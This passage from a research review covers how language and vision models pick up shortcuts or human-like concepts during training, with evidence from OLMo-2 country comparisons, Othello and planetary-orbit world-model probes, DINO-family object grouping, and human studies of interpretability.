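| 0.01% | Same | Lasts until the end | Never appears |
| 0.1% | Same | Brief | Appears around step 2,500 |
| 1% | Same | Absent | Appears within 1,000 steps |

The model therefore began with the frequency shortcut regardless of how much task data it had, but it got past shortcuts only when it had enough data. The threshold was between 100,000 and a million tokens of comparisons per pass through the data. This resembles the break-even point in Marty and colleagues' theory, where a complicated rule becomes worth learning once enough examples require it.

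To check for memorisation, Chan and colleagues trained another model with 1% task data but left 4,644 of the 23,220 country pairs out of the artificial sentences. The true areas eventually predicted the model's choices about as well on these pairs as on the others, so it had not simply memorised each answer. It might still have learned a ranking instead of areas. A model trained on the facts that Brazil is larger than Peru and Peru is larger than France can rank Brazil above France without having learned the area of any of them.

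Chan and colleagues also changed how often each country appeared. In the ordinary mixture, the most common country had about 6,800 times as many mentions as the rarest. When they selected text and wrote comparison sentences to reduce this ratio to 11, the frequency phase almost disappeared, and the correct comparison emerged earlier and more strongly. Uneven frequencies in the data therefore cause much of the frequency shortcut. However, the new selection also changed the topics of the text, for example by leaving out articles about American politics, and they could not separate the two effects.

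Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest a similar explanation for simplicity bias in general. Networks may favour simple patterns because those patterns occur disproportionately often, either in nature or because of how people collect data. The country experiment fits this idea, but it covers only one kind of task.

### The same order in larger models

Chan and colleagues then looked for the same phases in OLMo-2, a family of language models with public training data and checkpoints. These models learned from natural text without added comparisons.

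| OLMo-2 model | Starts to compare areas | Accuracy after the main stage of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | Never | 60.9% |
| 7 billion | Never | 64.7% |
| 13 billion | After about 1 trillion tokens | 74.4% |
| 32 billion | After about 400 billion tokens | 84.5% |

All four models relied first on frequency, then on position. This change can make a model worse at the task. The smallest model was right 66.7% of the time after 5 billion tokens but only 44.3% after 693 billion. Choosing the more familiar country is right more than half the time, while always choosing the first name is right exactly half the time when every pair appears in both orders. Training optimizes text prediction in general, so accuracy on any one question won't necessarily improve steadily. Chan and colleagues don't know what produces the preference for a position, but they suggest investigating circuits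 that copy words from earlier in the text.

The researchers also tested the 32-billion-parameter model on the areas and populations of American states, the birth years of famous people, the earnings of films and several other comparisons. In one version of each task the model had to pick the larger item, and in the other the smaller. At the earliest checkpoint, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers in 15 of the 18 versions. This was true of eight of the nine versions where it had to pick the smaller item, even though the more familiar name is usually wrong in those, so its early success did not come from partial knowledge of the answer. Later in training, when comparing birth years, the model chose the second name in both orders for 72.5% of pairs. It skipped phases on some tasks and never learned others, but the phases that did appear mostly came in the same order.

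The final phase did not remove the shortcuts completely either. At the end of the main stage of pretraining, the 32-billion-parameter model gave the correct country in both orders for 78.1% of pairs and the wrong one in both orders for 9.1%. For the other 12.8%, its answer depended on the order. Chan and colleagues examined frequency more closely in the small models, and found that accuracy remained higher to the end when the correct country was the more familiar one. A model trained on next-token prediction can thus learn to do more than follow a shortcut while the shortcut still influences its answers. The evidence at large scale is only observational, however, because the researchers did not retrain the OLMo-2 models on altered data.

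### Reweighting the training data

If frequent patterns crowd out rare ones, repeating the rare ones should help. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, analysed this idea in a simplified transformer that learns one feature at a time, starting with the one that has the most variance. If a feature has variance $\lambda$, the early part of learning it takes a time

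$$t = \frac{\tau}{\lambda^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon} - \frac{1}{v}\right)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the small weight that the feature starts with, $v$ is the weight it has to reach and $\tau$ is a constant. A feature with a tenth of the variance takes about 100 times as long. The analysis showed that sharpness-aware minimisation, an expensive training method that often generalises well, spreads the learning time more evenly across features. Gangavarapu and colleagues tried to get the same benefit more cheaply by changing the data.

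They tested the method by fine-tuning pretrained models on about 262,000 maths problems with solutions. They first trained a 70-million-parameter model for a third of one pass through the problems and labelled as "hard" the 38% on which its loss stayed high. Larger models then trained on a dataset with extra copies of the hard problems. Adding one copy of each hard problem would raise their share of the dataset from 38% to 55%. If a feature's variance rose in proportion, the formula implies that a model would learn it in about half the time.

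Average accuracy on six maths tests rose by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points across four models. A Gemma model with a billion parameters gained the most, rising from 17.3% to 20.5%. Extra copies of randomly chosen problems made almost no difference, and extra copies of easy ones lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points in the two models tested. The gain therefore didn't come from longer training.

These results show that the choice of examples matters, but not that the models switched from shortcuts to better concepts. Nobody measured which features the models used before and after, and hard problems may instead teach more mathematics. Chan and colleagues provide better evidence because they changed the data during pretraining and observed the change in strategy. A developer who wants to repeat their experiment for a less tangible concept, such as honesty, would need to know which examples a shortcut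 gets wrong.

### A test for world models

Choosing France over Brazil produces wrong answers, which makes the shortcut easy to notice. But a model can also perform its training task almost perfectly and still fail to apply the intended concept elsewhere. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this, called the inductive bias probe, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* The test trains the model on many small new tasks and examines how the model generalises from them, unlike a linear probe.

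The researchers begin with a world model, which assigns every input to a state. In a board game, for instance, the input is the list of moves and the state is the resulting board. They give each state a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on about 100 labelled inputs, and record its predictions for other inputs. They then repeat this with new random labels. If $\phi(x)$ is the state of input $x$ and $m_D(x)$ is the prediction after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, the two measures are

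$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB is high when the model gives the same prediction for inputs that share a state, and D-IB is high when its predictions for inputs in different states vary independently.

In a small example, a walker starts at position 1 on a line and can step right, step left or stay. The table gives invented predictions from four rounds of fine-tuning.

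| Moves | Final position | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, stay, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, right | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top two sequences end in the same place and get the same prediction in three of four rounds, so R-IB for this pair is 0.75. A perfect learner would score 1. The top and bottom sequences end in different places and get different predictions in two of four rounds, so D-IB is 0.5. This is the highest expected score, because random labels for two positions agree half the time. The test needs both measures because a model that always predicted 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

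### The walker and the board

They trained five kinds of model to predict the walker's moves on lines with two to five positions, and the moves in Othello games. In Othello, a player who traps a row of the opponent's discs turns them over, so the board depends on the whole history of the game. At least 99% of every model's top predictions were legal moves. The table compares pretrained and untrained versions of the transformer and Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, on the new tasks.

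| Model | Line of five: respects states | Line of five: distinguishes states | Othello: respects states | Othello: distinguishes states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba-2, untrained | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| Mamba-2, pretrained | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the line task, pretraining made both models more likely to treat equivalent sequences alike, although they remained far from perfect. On Othello, pretraining made the transformer no better at recognising equivalent boards and worse at telling different ones apart.

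Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models grouped together states with the same legal next moves. The transformer did tend to give similar predictions for different boards with the same legal moves. Its score for distinguishing them was 0.46, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. All five kinds of model showed this gap on both tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reconstruct the board, it often misplaced some discs but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

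This may also explain why scores on the line were high for short lines and fell as the line got longer. On a line of two or three positions, the legal moves are enough to identify the walker's position. On a line of five, the walker can step either way from positions 2, 3 and 4, so predicting the next move doesn't require a model to distinguish them. The difference matters a few moves later, but a transformer can reread the whole history then. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) traces the grouping in Othello models to the part of the training signal that comes directly from the next token. It attributes the rest of the board representation partly to "pre-caching", in which a model computes something now because later predictions will need it.

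Other results for Othello are more favourable to pretraining. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked earlier linear and nonlinear probes of an Othello model against a summary of the moves that ignores flipped discs. It concludes that the evidence for a board representation is strongest when the probe labels discs as the current player's or the opponent's, rather than as black or white. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) notes that editing the decoded board changes the model's moves. The model therefore relies on the board to play Othello, although it doesn't use it consistently when learning something new.

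Vafa and colleagues' transfer tests also complicate their conclusion. They fine-tuned the models to report which colour had more discs on the board, which half of the board held more black discs, and whether black had more discs along the edges. Pretraining helped all five kinds of model on all three tasks. On the disc count, the transformer's accuracy rose from 75.4% to 95.6%. The inductive bias probe may be harder because it gives every board an unrelated random label, so a model has to treat each board as distinct, whereas similar boards have similar disc counts. Most later tasks probably resemble the count more than the random labels, so a model that scores low on the probe may still have learned something useful about the board from pretraining.

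The score also depends on the number of labelled examples. When the researchers increased it from 10 to 500, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards rose from 0.36 to 0.85, while its score for respecting them fell from 0.86 to 0.58. All the boards came from the first ten moves of a game. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) argues more broadly that tests that adapt the model invasively can corrupt the physical knowledge they are meant to measure. This objection probably applies to fine-tuning, because it changes the model's weights.

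### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment used planets. The astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets follow ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that depends on the masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the sun and the planet and the distance $r$ between them:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions with Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in positions outside its training data. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 small tasks that depended on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. It often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits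 in similar states.

They also fine-tuned it to predict the force itself and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. On five samples of simulated solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which leaves out distance. When the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple predictor, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. The search could therefore find the law when a predictor used the right quantities, but the simple predictor had a much easier task because it didn't have to infer them from a list of positions.

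### How to get Newton back

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to three missing inductive biases. They corrected each with a general change to the training, without building the law of gravity into the model.

They began with space. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the model started with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe could recover only 86% of the variation in position from the model's tokens. On a simpler task with one coordinate, Liu and colleagues found that the unexplained share followed

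$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where $R^2$ is the share of variation that the probe recovers, $D$ is the number of training tokens and $V$ the number of bins. Twice as many bins make the unexplained share about 2.5 times as large, while twice as much data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. Replacing the bins with ordinary continuous coordinates avoids the problem.

With continuous coordinates, small errors also accumulated when the model predicted many steps ahead, and simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, so the model learned to recover from imperfect inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave more accurate orbits than bins at every dataset size they tested.

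The model still did not represent forces precisely until they shortened its memory to two positions. Newton's law needs no more, because the current position $\vec r_t$ and the previous one $\vec r_{t-1}$ approximately determine the next:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\|\vec r_t\|^3}$$

where $M$ is the mass of the sun and $\Delta t$ the time between positions. Linear probes then gave the following results.

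| Positions in memory | Force: $R^2$ | Shape of the ellipse: $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |

The model represented the force that moves the planet when its memory was short, and the ellipse that the planet follows when its memory was long. Both are human concepts, and neither is a shortcut in the usual sense, since planets do follow ellipses. The model with the longer memory also predicted more accurately, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Better prediction therefore favoured Kepler's ellipse over Newton's force, and getting the model to represent the force meant limiting its memory and accepting less accurate predictions.

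This reply doesn't fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Linear probes show that the force is decodable, whereas the original test measured whether a model would use it on new tasks. The new simulated data were also simpler, because every sun had the same mass, while the original suns ranged from half to five times the mass of our own. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but not how strongly its sun pulls. With suns of different masses, a model would need at least one more position, so the right length of memory depends on what varies in the data.

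### From small models to frontier systems

The models in the Othello and planet experiments were small, purpose-built, and trained only on moves or coordinates. Their results do not set a limit for current frontier systems, which are far larger and also learn from textbooks that explain gravity. The experiments show which shortcuts a training objective allows and which changes remove them. Model size was one such change in the country comparisons, where only the two largest OLMo-2 models learned to use the areas.

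Vafa and colleagues gave a small force-prediction test to three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's position at 450 moments, with the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the answers were poor, and the formulas that best fitted them were not Newton's. But the prompt did not identify the numbers as forces, the test covered only five solar systems, and newer models have replaced all three. The result therefore doesn't show what current models can do, or what those three could have done with a clearer prompt.

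Trained language models sometimes answer from a shortcut even when they can supply the relevant facts. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer, and also asked for the underlying numbers, in this case the rivers' lengths. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, surface cues predicted the answers better than the models' own numbers did. Models with 32 billion parameters relied on their numbers more when those numbers were more reliable, and did better overall even when a smaller model's numbers were more accurate. Prompting the models to reason step by step moved models of every size towards using their numbers, so a change in the prompt can be enough to make a model use knowledge it already has.

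## Comparing vision models with human perception

Researchers compare vision models with people by asking which parts of a scene belong to one object, which of three objects is the odd one out, or what a signal inside a model seems to detect. The results can seem to conflict. In one study, DINOv3 predicts how people group a scene into objects better than any other model tested, but in another it finds objects far less reliably than its 2021 predecessor, DINO.

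### Two dots on one object

Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*, showed 72 undergraduates photographs of everyday scenes with one dot at the centre and another elsewhere. The students pressed a button to report whether the two dots lay on the same object. Each of 255 photographs appeared in four versions, with the dots near or far apart and on the same or different objects, which made 1,020 trials. The distances were the same in same-object and different-object trials, so the students could not succeed by judging distance alone.

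The students answered correctly about 90% of the time, and their reaction times showed how hard each pair was to group. They were fastest when the dots were close together on one object. They took longer when, for example, the dots lay on parts with different textures or on a narrow part of the object.

A vision transformer represents an image patch by patch. Adeli and colleagues trained a small network, called a readout, to answer "same" or "different" from the representations of the two patches under the dots. They trained it on about 30,000 examples made from other photographs, in which annotators had outlined the objects. They also trained other readouts to predict the students' average reaction times, and tested those readouts on trials left out of training.

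| Model | Trained on | Grouping accuracy | Reaction-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Large dataset, no labels | 91.9% | 0.83 |
| DINOv2 | Large dataset, no labels | 89.0% | 0.77 |
| Masked autoencoder | Smaller dataset, no labels | 80.7% | 0.74 |
| DINO | Smaller dataset, no labels | 76.5% | 0.71 |
| Supervised transformer | Large dataset, labels | 72.2% | 0.59 |
| Supervised transformer | Smaller dataset, labels | 70.6% | 0.59 |

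The reaction-time score is the correlation between predicted and actual times, divided by 0.42, the correlation between the average times of two halves of the students. A score of 1 therefore means that a model predicts one half's times as well as the other half does. A perfect model could score above 1 because each half's average is noisy, so a score of 0.83 leaves more room for improvement than it seems to.

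All six models in the table have the same basic architecture, so the training must account for most of the differences. Data alone can't explain them, since both self-supervised models trained on the smaller dataset did better than the supervised model trained on the large one. A convolutional network, which has a different architecture, reached 86.7% after learning to imitate DINOv3, while the best one trained on labels reached 67.4%.

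Adeli and colleagues also tried to transfer DINOv3's advantage to the supervised transformers. They fine-tuned the last block of each transformer to match DINOv3's similarities between every pair of patches in an image, while still training it to classify photographs. The reaction-time scores rose from 0.59 to 0.72 and 0.70. Copying DINOv3's single summary of the whole image had no such effect, so the gain depended on how the model relates patches to one another.

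### Patterns in white noise

Pareidolia is the tendency to see meaningful patterns in random or ambiguous images. For example, people who expect to see faces or letters report them in about a third of images that contain only random noise. Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave vision models a similar test in *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*. Every pixel in white noise is random and independent of its neighbours, so any smooth pattern across a model's patches must come from the model.

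They examined the keys in the last layer, the vectors a transformer uses to decide how patches exchange information. They ranked directions by how much the keys varied along them, then kept the top ones until neighbouring patches no longer had similar values. This left 13 directions in the base-size DINOv3, which is much smaller than the 7-billion-parameter version, and 62 in the base-size DINOv2. The 13 DINOv3 directions formed smooth waves when mapped onto the image.

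For natural photographs, the same directions accounted for most of the variance in the keys of DINOv3 (2% of directions, 65% of the variance) and DINOv2 (8% of directions, 53% of the variance), but for little of it in DINO.

A dominant pattern like this interferes with methods that find objects without any trained readout. Lin and colleagues used one that links patches with similar keys, splits them into two groups and draws a box around one group. The box counts as correct if it overlaps enough with an object that annotators marked. On VOC07, a standard collection of photographs, the method was correct 68.7% of the time with DINO's keys and 42.5% with DINOv3's. With DINOv2 and DINOv3, it often drew a huge box along two edges of the photograph. On 50 new images of white noise, it drew the same box every time with DINOv3's keys.

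To correct this, Lin and colleagues multiplied the keys' values along each of the 13 directions by

$$\alpha_j = \sqrt{\frac{\text{median variance of the other directions}}{\lambda_j}}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along direction $j$, with all variances measured on one noise image. A direction with 100 times the median variance shrinks to a tenth of its size. This correction needs no training and no labels.

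| Photographs | DINOv3 | DINOv3, corrected | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC07 | 42.5% | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| COCO20K | 27.0% | 58.7% | 59.0% |

Shrinking 13 random directions left the VOC07 score at 42.6%, so the choice of directions mattered. When the researchers shrank the 13 chosen directions by the same factor, halving the values produced most of the improvement. Halving divides the variance by four, which would reduce a 65% share of the total variance to about 32%, so the pattern would no longer account for most of the differences between patches.

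They also did the reverse, adding DINOv3's noise pattern to DINO's keys. Once the pattern accounted for about as much of the variance as it does in DINOv3, DINO's score fell to DINOv3's level. The pattern lowered the score just as much when it was shuffled across the patches, so the drop came from its share of the variance and not from its wavy shape.

### The cost of predicting patches

DINO trains only a summary of the whole image, by requiring the summaries of different crops to agree. DINOv2 and DINOv3 add a patch-level loss, which trains the model to predict the features of hidden patches from the visible ones. Lin and colleagues suspected that this loss keeps the noise patterns strong. They measured the share of a model's response to noise that is the same for every noise image, from 0 to 1. All the models had strong patterns in their middle layers. By the last layer, the share had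 fallen to 0.22 in DINO but was still 0.76 in DINOv2 and 0.95 in DINOv3. Across 24 self-supervised models, those with a patch-level loss scored between 0.48 and 0.96, and those without scored between 0.08 and 0.24.

Published models differ in many ways, so Lin and colleagues also trained two small transformers from scratch on the same images in the same order. One used DINO's loss and the other added a patch-level loss. Within ten passes through the data, the model with the patch-level loss developed a strong pattern in its last layer, which stayed stronger than the other model's for the rest of training. It ended 5.6 points worse than the other model at finding objects. They also continued training two copies of a published model that already had a patch-level loss, removing that loss from one. The pattern weakened in that copy, which ended 8.4 points ahead of the other at finding objects.

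These experiments are good evidence that the patch-level loss causes the effect, but in the first pair only the model with that loss saw images with hidden patches, so the masking itself could have contributed. Lin and colleagues' explanation for the effect is more speculative. They suggest that a model trained to guess what is in hidden patches learns strong expectations, which show up even when the image contains nothing. The earlier masking experiments also showed that what a model has to predict about hidden patches can make its representation worse.

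### Why both results can be true

A trained readout tests whether object membership can be decoded from a model's patch features, while grouping patches by raw similarity tests whether object membership dominates those features. Patch-level training seems to make object membership easier to decode but less dominant. Masked autoencoders, DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn to predict patches, and all three beat DINO when Adeli and colleagues trained a readout. But DINOv2 and DINOv3 fell well behind DINO when Lin and colleagues used no readout. A readout can learn to ignore the 13 directions, just as a classifier could ignore the ground colour in the earlier table of four photographs.

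Lin and colleagues' tests with labels support this. Their correction raised DINOv3's score for finding objects on VOC07 by 25.6 points, but it didn't change the model's accuracy with a trained linear classifier, either at labelling the regions of a scene (51.7%) or at classifying photographs (77.2%). The representation therefore already contained information about the objects before the correction. Of the two small transformers trained from scratch, the one with the patch-level loss was worse at finding objects but better at classifying whole images by their nearest neighbours (69.7% against 66.3%).

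One of Adeli and colleagues' results fits this account less well. They also compared patches by raw similarity, with no readout, and DINOv3 still ranked first. For each photograph, they measured how consistently the patches most similar to the central one lay on the same object. Across nine models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the reaction-time scores.

The two untrained tests involve different tasks, however. Adeli and colleagues started from a patch they knew was on an object, whereas Lin and colleagues' method had to find the object and could easily split the photograph along a wave instead. A smooth wave might even help in Adeli and colleagues' test, because it makes nearby patches look alike and nearby patches often belong to the same object. The studies also used different vectors. Adeli and colleagues compared the model's final outputs, for which Lin and colleagues'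 correction made a smaller difference, raising DINOv3's score on VOC07 from 47.5% to 57.8%. Which feature dominates therefore depends on which of the model's vectors a researcher compares, and why.

### Choosing the odd one out

To study how people categorize objects, psychologists often show them three pictures and ask which is the odd one out. The other two are the pair the person considers most similar. With enough choices, researchers can estimate how similar people find any two objects in the collection. The largest such dataset, THINGS, contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects.

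The same test works on a model without further training. If $x_i$ is the model's representation of picture $i$, the similarity of two pictures is $S_{ij} = x_i^\top x_j$, and the odd one out is the picture outside the most similar pair. In the earlier invented example, the cow on grass was (10, 1), the horse on grass (10, −1) and the cow on sand (−10, 1). The similarity is 99 for the two pictures on grass and −99 for the two cows, so the model's odd one out is the cow on sand, while most people would probably pick the horse. If the second number in each representation were 100 times as large, the similarity of the two cows would be 9,900 and the model's odd one out would also be the horse. The test therefore measures which features dominate the representation.

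Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, used the odd-one-out task to test whether models share the hierarchy of human categories, in which a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal. They collected a new set of human choices, called Levels, with three kinds of question. Some compared three things from broadly different categories, some three things within one category, and some two members of a category and an outsider. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on human judgements and tested them again.

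| Kind of question | Models before | Models after | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of a kind and an outsider | 70–94% | 93–94% | 89% |

The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. A model can score higher than this by learning what most people choose. If 60% of people pick the same picture on each question, a model that always picks that picture will match the majority every time, while a typical person will match it 60% of the time.

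Before fine-tuning, most models could spot an outsider but did poorly on broad categories. A standard classifier, trained on labels, placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of their similar colours, textures or backgrounds. It scored 36% on broad categories, barely better than guessing, while the self-supervised DINOv2 scored highest, with 57%. The classifier's failure to learn the broader arrangement isn't surprising, because training on labels rewards a model for separating lizards from lettuces but not for placing lizards nearer to fish than to lettuces. DINOv2 had learned much of this arrangement from images alone.

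### Teaching a model human similarities

THINGS has too few pictures to retrain a large model on, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used it to train a teacher. They started with a model trained on images and captions, and learned a linear transformation $x' = Wx + b$ to bring its choices closer to people's. A penalty kept $W$ close to a uniform rescaling to preserve the model's finer distinctions. The teacher's choices then matched people's on 61.7% of the THINGS questions, close to the 66.7% limit set by disagreement among people.

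Next, they used the teacher to sort ImageNet photographs into clusters and drew sets of three, two from one cluster and one from another. For each set, the teacher estimated the probability that people would consider each pair the most similar. The researchers fine-tuned other models to reproduce these probabilities. On THINGS, the classifier's agreement with people rose from about 35% to 60%. Agreement also improved in tests in which people rated pairs of pictures or arranged many pictures on a screen. In these tests, correlations with human judgements of broad similarity ranged from 0.045 to 0.508 before fine-tuning and from 0.655 to 0.760 afterwards, according to Muttenthaler and colleagues' 2024 preprint.

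Fine-tuning also made models more uncertain about the questions that people took longer to answer. The size of this effect is unclear for broad categories because the published article gives correlations of 0.479 to 0.506, while the preprint gives 0.331 to 0.376.

The linear transformation can't add information to the teacher, so the teacher's gain shows that a human-like arrangement was already decodable from a model trained on captions. The other models' gains are harder to interpret, because fine-tuning changed the whole network and the teacher's clusters reflected information learned from captions. Fine-tuning may have only changed the weight of distinctions DINOv2 already made, or it may have added new ones.

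Fine-tuning helped most when labelled examples were scarce. With one labelled picture per category, a linear classifier did better after fine-tuning in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. This fits the earlier argument that a classifier with few examples tends to generalise from whichever feature is dominant. Fine-tuned models also did up to 9.5 points better on photographs that people recognise but models often misclassify.

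Aligning a model with people's judgements doesn't always make it better at predicting how they learn. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) used 86 pretrained models to predict how people learned new categories and numerical relationships from natural images. Three earlier sets of human-aligned representations did not consistently improve these predictions over the original representations. Training set size was one of the main influences on how well a model predicted people's choices, and many of the best models were trained on both images and text.

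### How fine is a fine distinction?

Another comparison on THINGS seems to reverse the finding about broad categories. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, reported that self-supervised models captured broad categories but missed finer distinctions. Their method resembles laying two unlabelled maps of the same cities over each other, using only the distances between the cities. It finds the matching $\Gamma$ that minimises

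$$\sum_{i,j,k,l} (D_{ij} - D'_{kl})^2\, \Gamma_{ik}\, \Gamma_{jl}$$

where $D_{ij}$ is how different people find objects $i$ and $j$, $D'_{kl}$ is how different objects $k$ and $l$ are in the model, and $\Gamma_{ik}$ is how strongly the method matches object $i$ on the human map to object $k$ on the model's. If the two maps have the same layout, each object should end up matched to itself.

A random guess among 1,854 objects would be right about 0.05% of the time. CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, was right about 20% of the time. Models trained on images alone did no better than chance at identifying the exact object, but they matched objects to the right broad category more often than chance, and their representations contained clusters that resembled human categories.

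The two studies define "fine" differently. Muttenthaler and colleagues asked about three items from one category, such as three dogs, and a model can answer such questions correctly even if it misplaces dogs relative to everything else. Takahashi and colleagues identified each object only by its distances to all the others, so errors in the broad arrangement can prevent a dog from being matched correctly. They also tested older self-supervised methods, such as SimCLR, but not DINOv2. The studies largely agree that image-only models learn an imperfect version of how humans arrange broad categories. Captions seem to help with what these models miss, but people wrote the captions, so the improvement isn't evidence that images alone lead to human concepts.

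People's judgements also depend on what else they are looking at. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dog, a canoe and a cart pulled by a horse. A model without context picked the dog as the odd one out, because the other two pictures show vehicles. When a picture of a deer was added as context, people picked the canoe, because the other two contain animals. Letting the context picture change the weight of each feature improved the prediction of human choices by up to 15%. No fixed arrangement of pictures can agree with people in every context, so a model's score on THINGS measures its agreement with one average of human judgements.

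### Can people recognise what a model detects?

A model could sort pictures as people do and still build its categories from parts that nobody would recognise. To examine the parts, researchers need to separate them, because a single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder does this by learning a large collection of directions and rebuilding each representation from a few of them:

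$$h \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j, \qquad \text{with at most } K \text{ of the } a_j \text{ not equal to zero}$$

Here $h$ is the model's representation of a patch, $b$ is a constant vector, the $d_j$ are the learned directions, and each $a_j$ is how strongly $d_j$ is active. Because only a few directions can be active at once, each tends to stand for something more specific, such as a texture or a part of an animal. A direction found this way is a component of the representation, which may or may not correspond to a human concept.

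Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, studied that question with 377 participants. They trained sparse autoencoders with $K = 38$ on six models, which gave 7,680 components for each base-size model. They showed participants nine photographs that strongly activated a component, heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. Some participants then clicked where they expected the component to be active in a new photograph. Others described the component in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

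| Model | Locating (chance is 50) | Fit of description (chance is 0.19) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, base size | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

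A locating score of 100 means a click on the most active spot, and 50 means a click on one of average activity. CLIP scored how well the descriptions matched the photographs. The four foundation models, large pretrained models that developers reuse for many tasks, all did worse than the supervised model of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's components, but they were worst at locating them and agreed least on what the components were.

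Earlier studies asked people which of two new images activated a component. Colin and colleagues repeated that test with example photographs that contained almost no information about the component. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently by ruling out the wrong answer. Asking people to click or write a description avoids this problem.

The supervised models may have had a different advantage, because Colin and colleagues tested the components that mattered most for sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories, the same categories those models were trained on. Components of DINOv2 or CLIP that are useful for other purposes might be easier or harder to recognise. The autoencoders also add some uncertainty. When the researchers retrained them from a different random start, only about half of the components of DINOv3 and CLIP reappeared,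 compared with 80% for the base-size supervised model. Using only the components that reappeared changed the locating scores by at most 3.3 points, and the supervised models stayed ahead.

### What made components recognisable

Components were easier to understand when they were active in a small area. Across the six models, the average concentration of activity correlated with both the locating score (0.91) and the fit of the descriptions (0.99). A small active area shows people something specific, such as an eye or a wheel, whereas a component active across half a photograph could reflect many things in it. DINOv3's training encourages local features, which may be why its components were easier to locate than DINOv2's.

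Agreement with people about broad similarity on THINGS also predicted the locating score (0.84) and the fit of the descriptions (0.85). Agreement about fine visual similarity did not, and neither did attention to the same parts of a picture as people. Accuracy at classifying photographs, labelling the regions of a scene or grouping patches into objects also did not significantly predict how recognisable a model's components were. A model that does well in a test like Adeli and colleagues' may therefore still be hard for people to interpret.

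However, six models are too few to show that ability and interpretability are unrelated. The correlation between how well the models labelled regions and how well the descriptions fit was −0.77, which would be a strong relationship if it held up in a larger sample. It is also hard to separate the effects of local activity and broad similarity with so few models.

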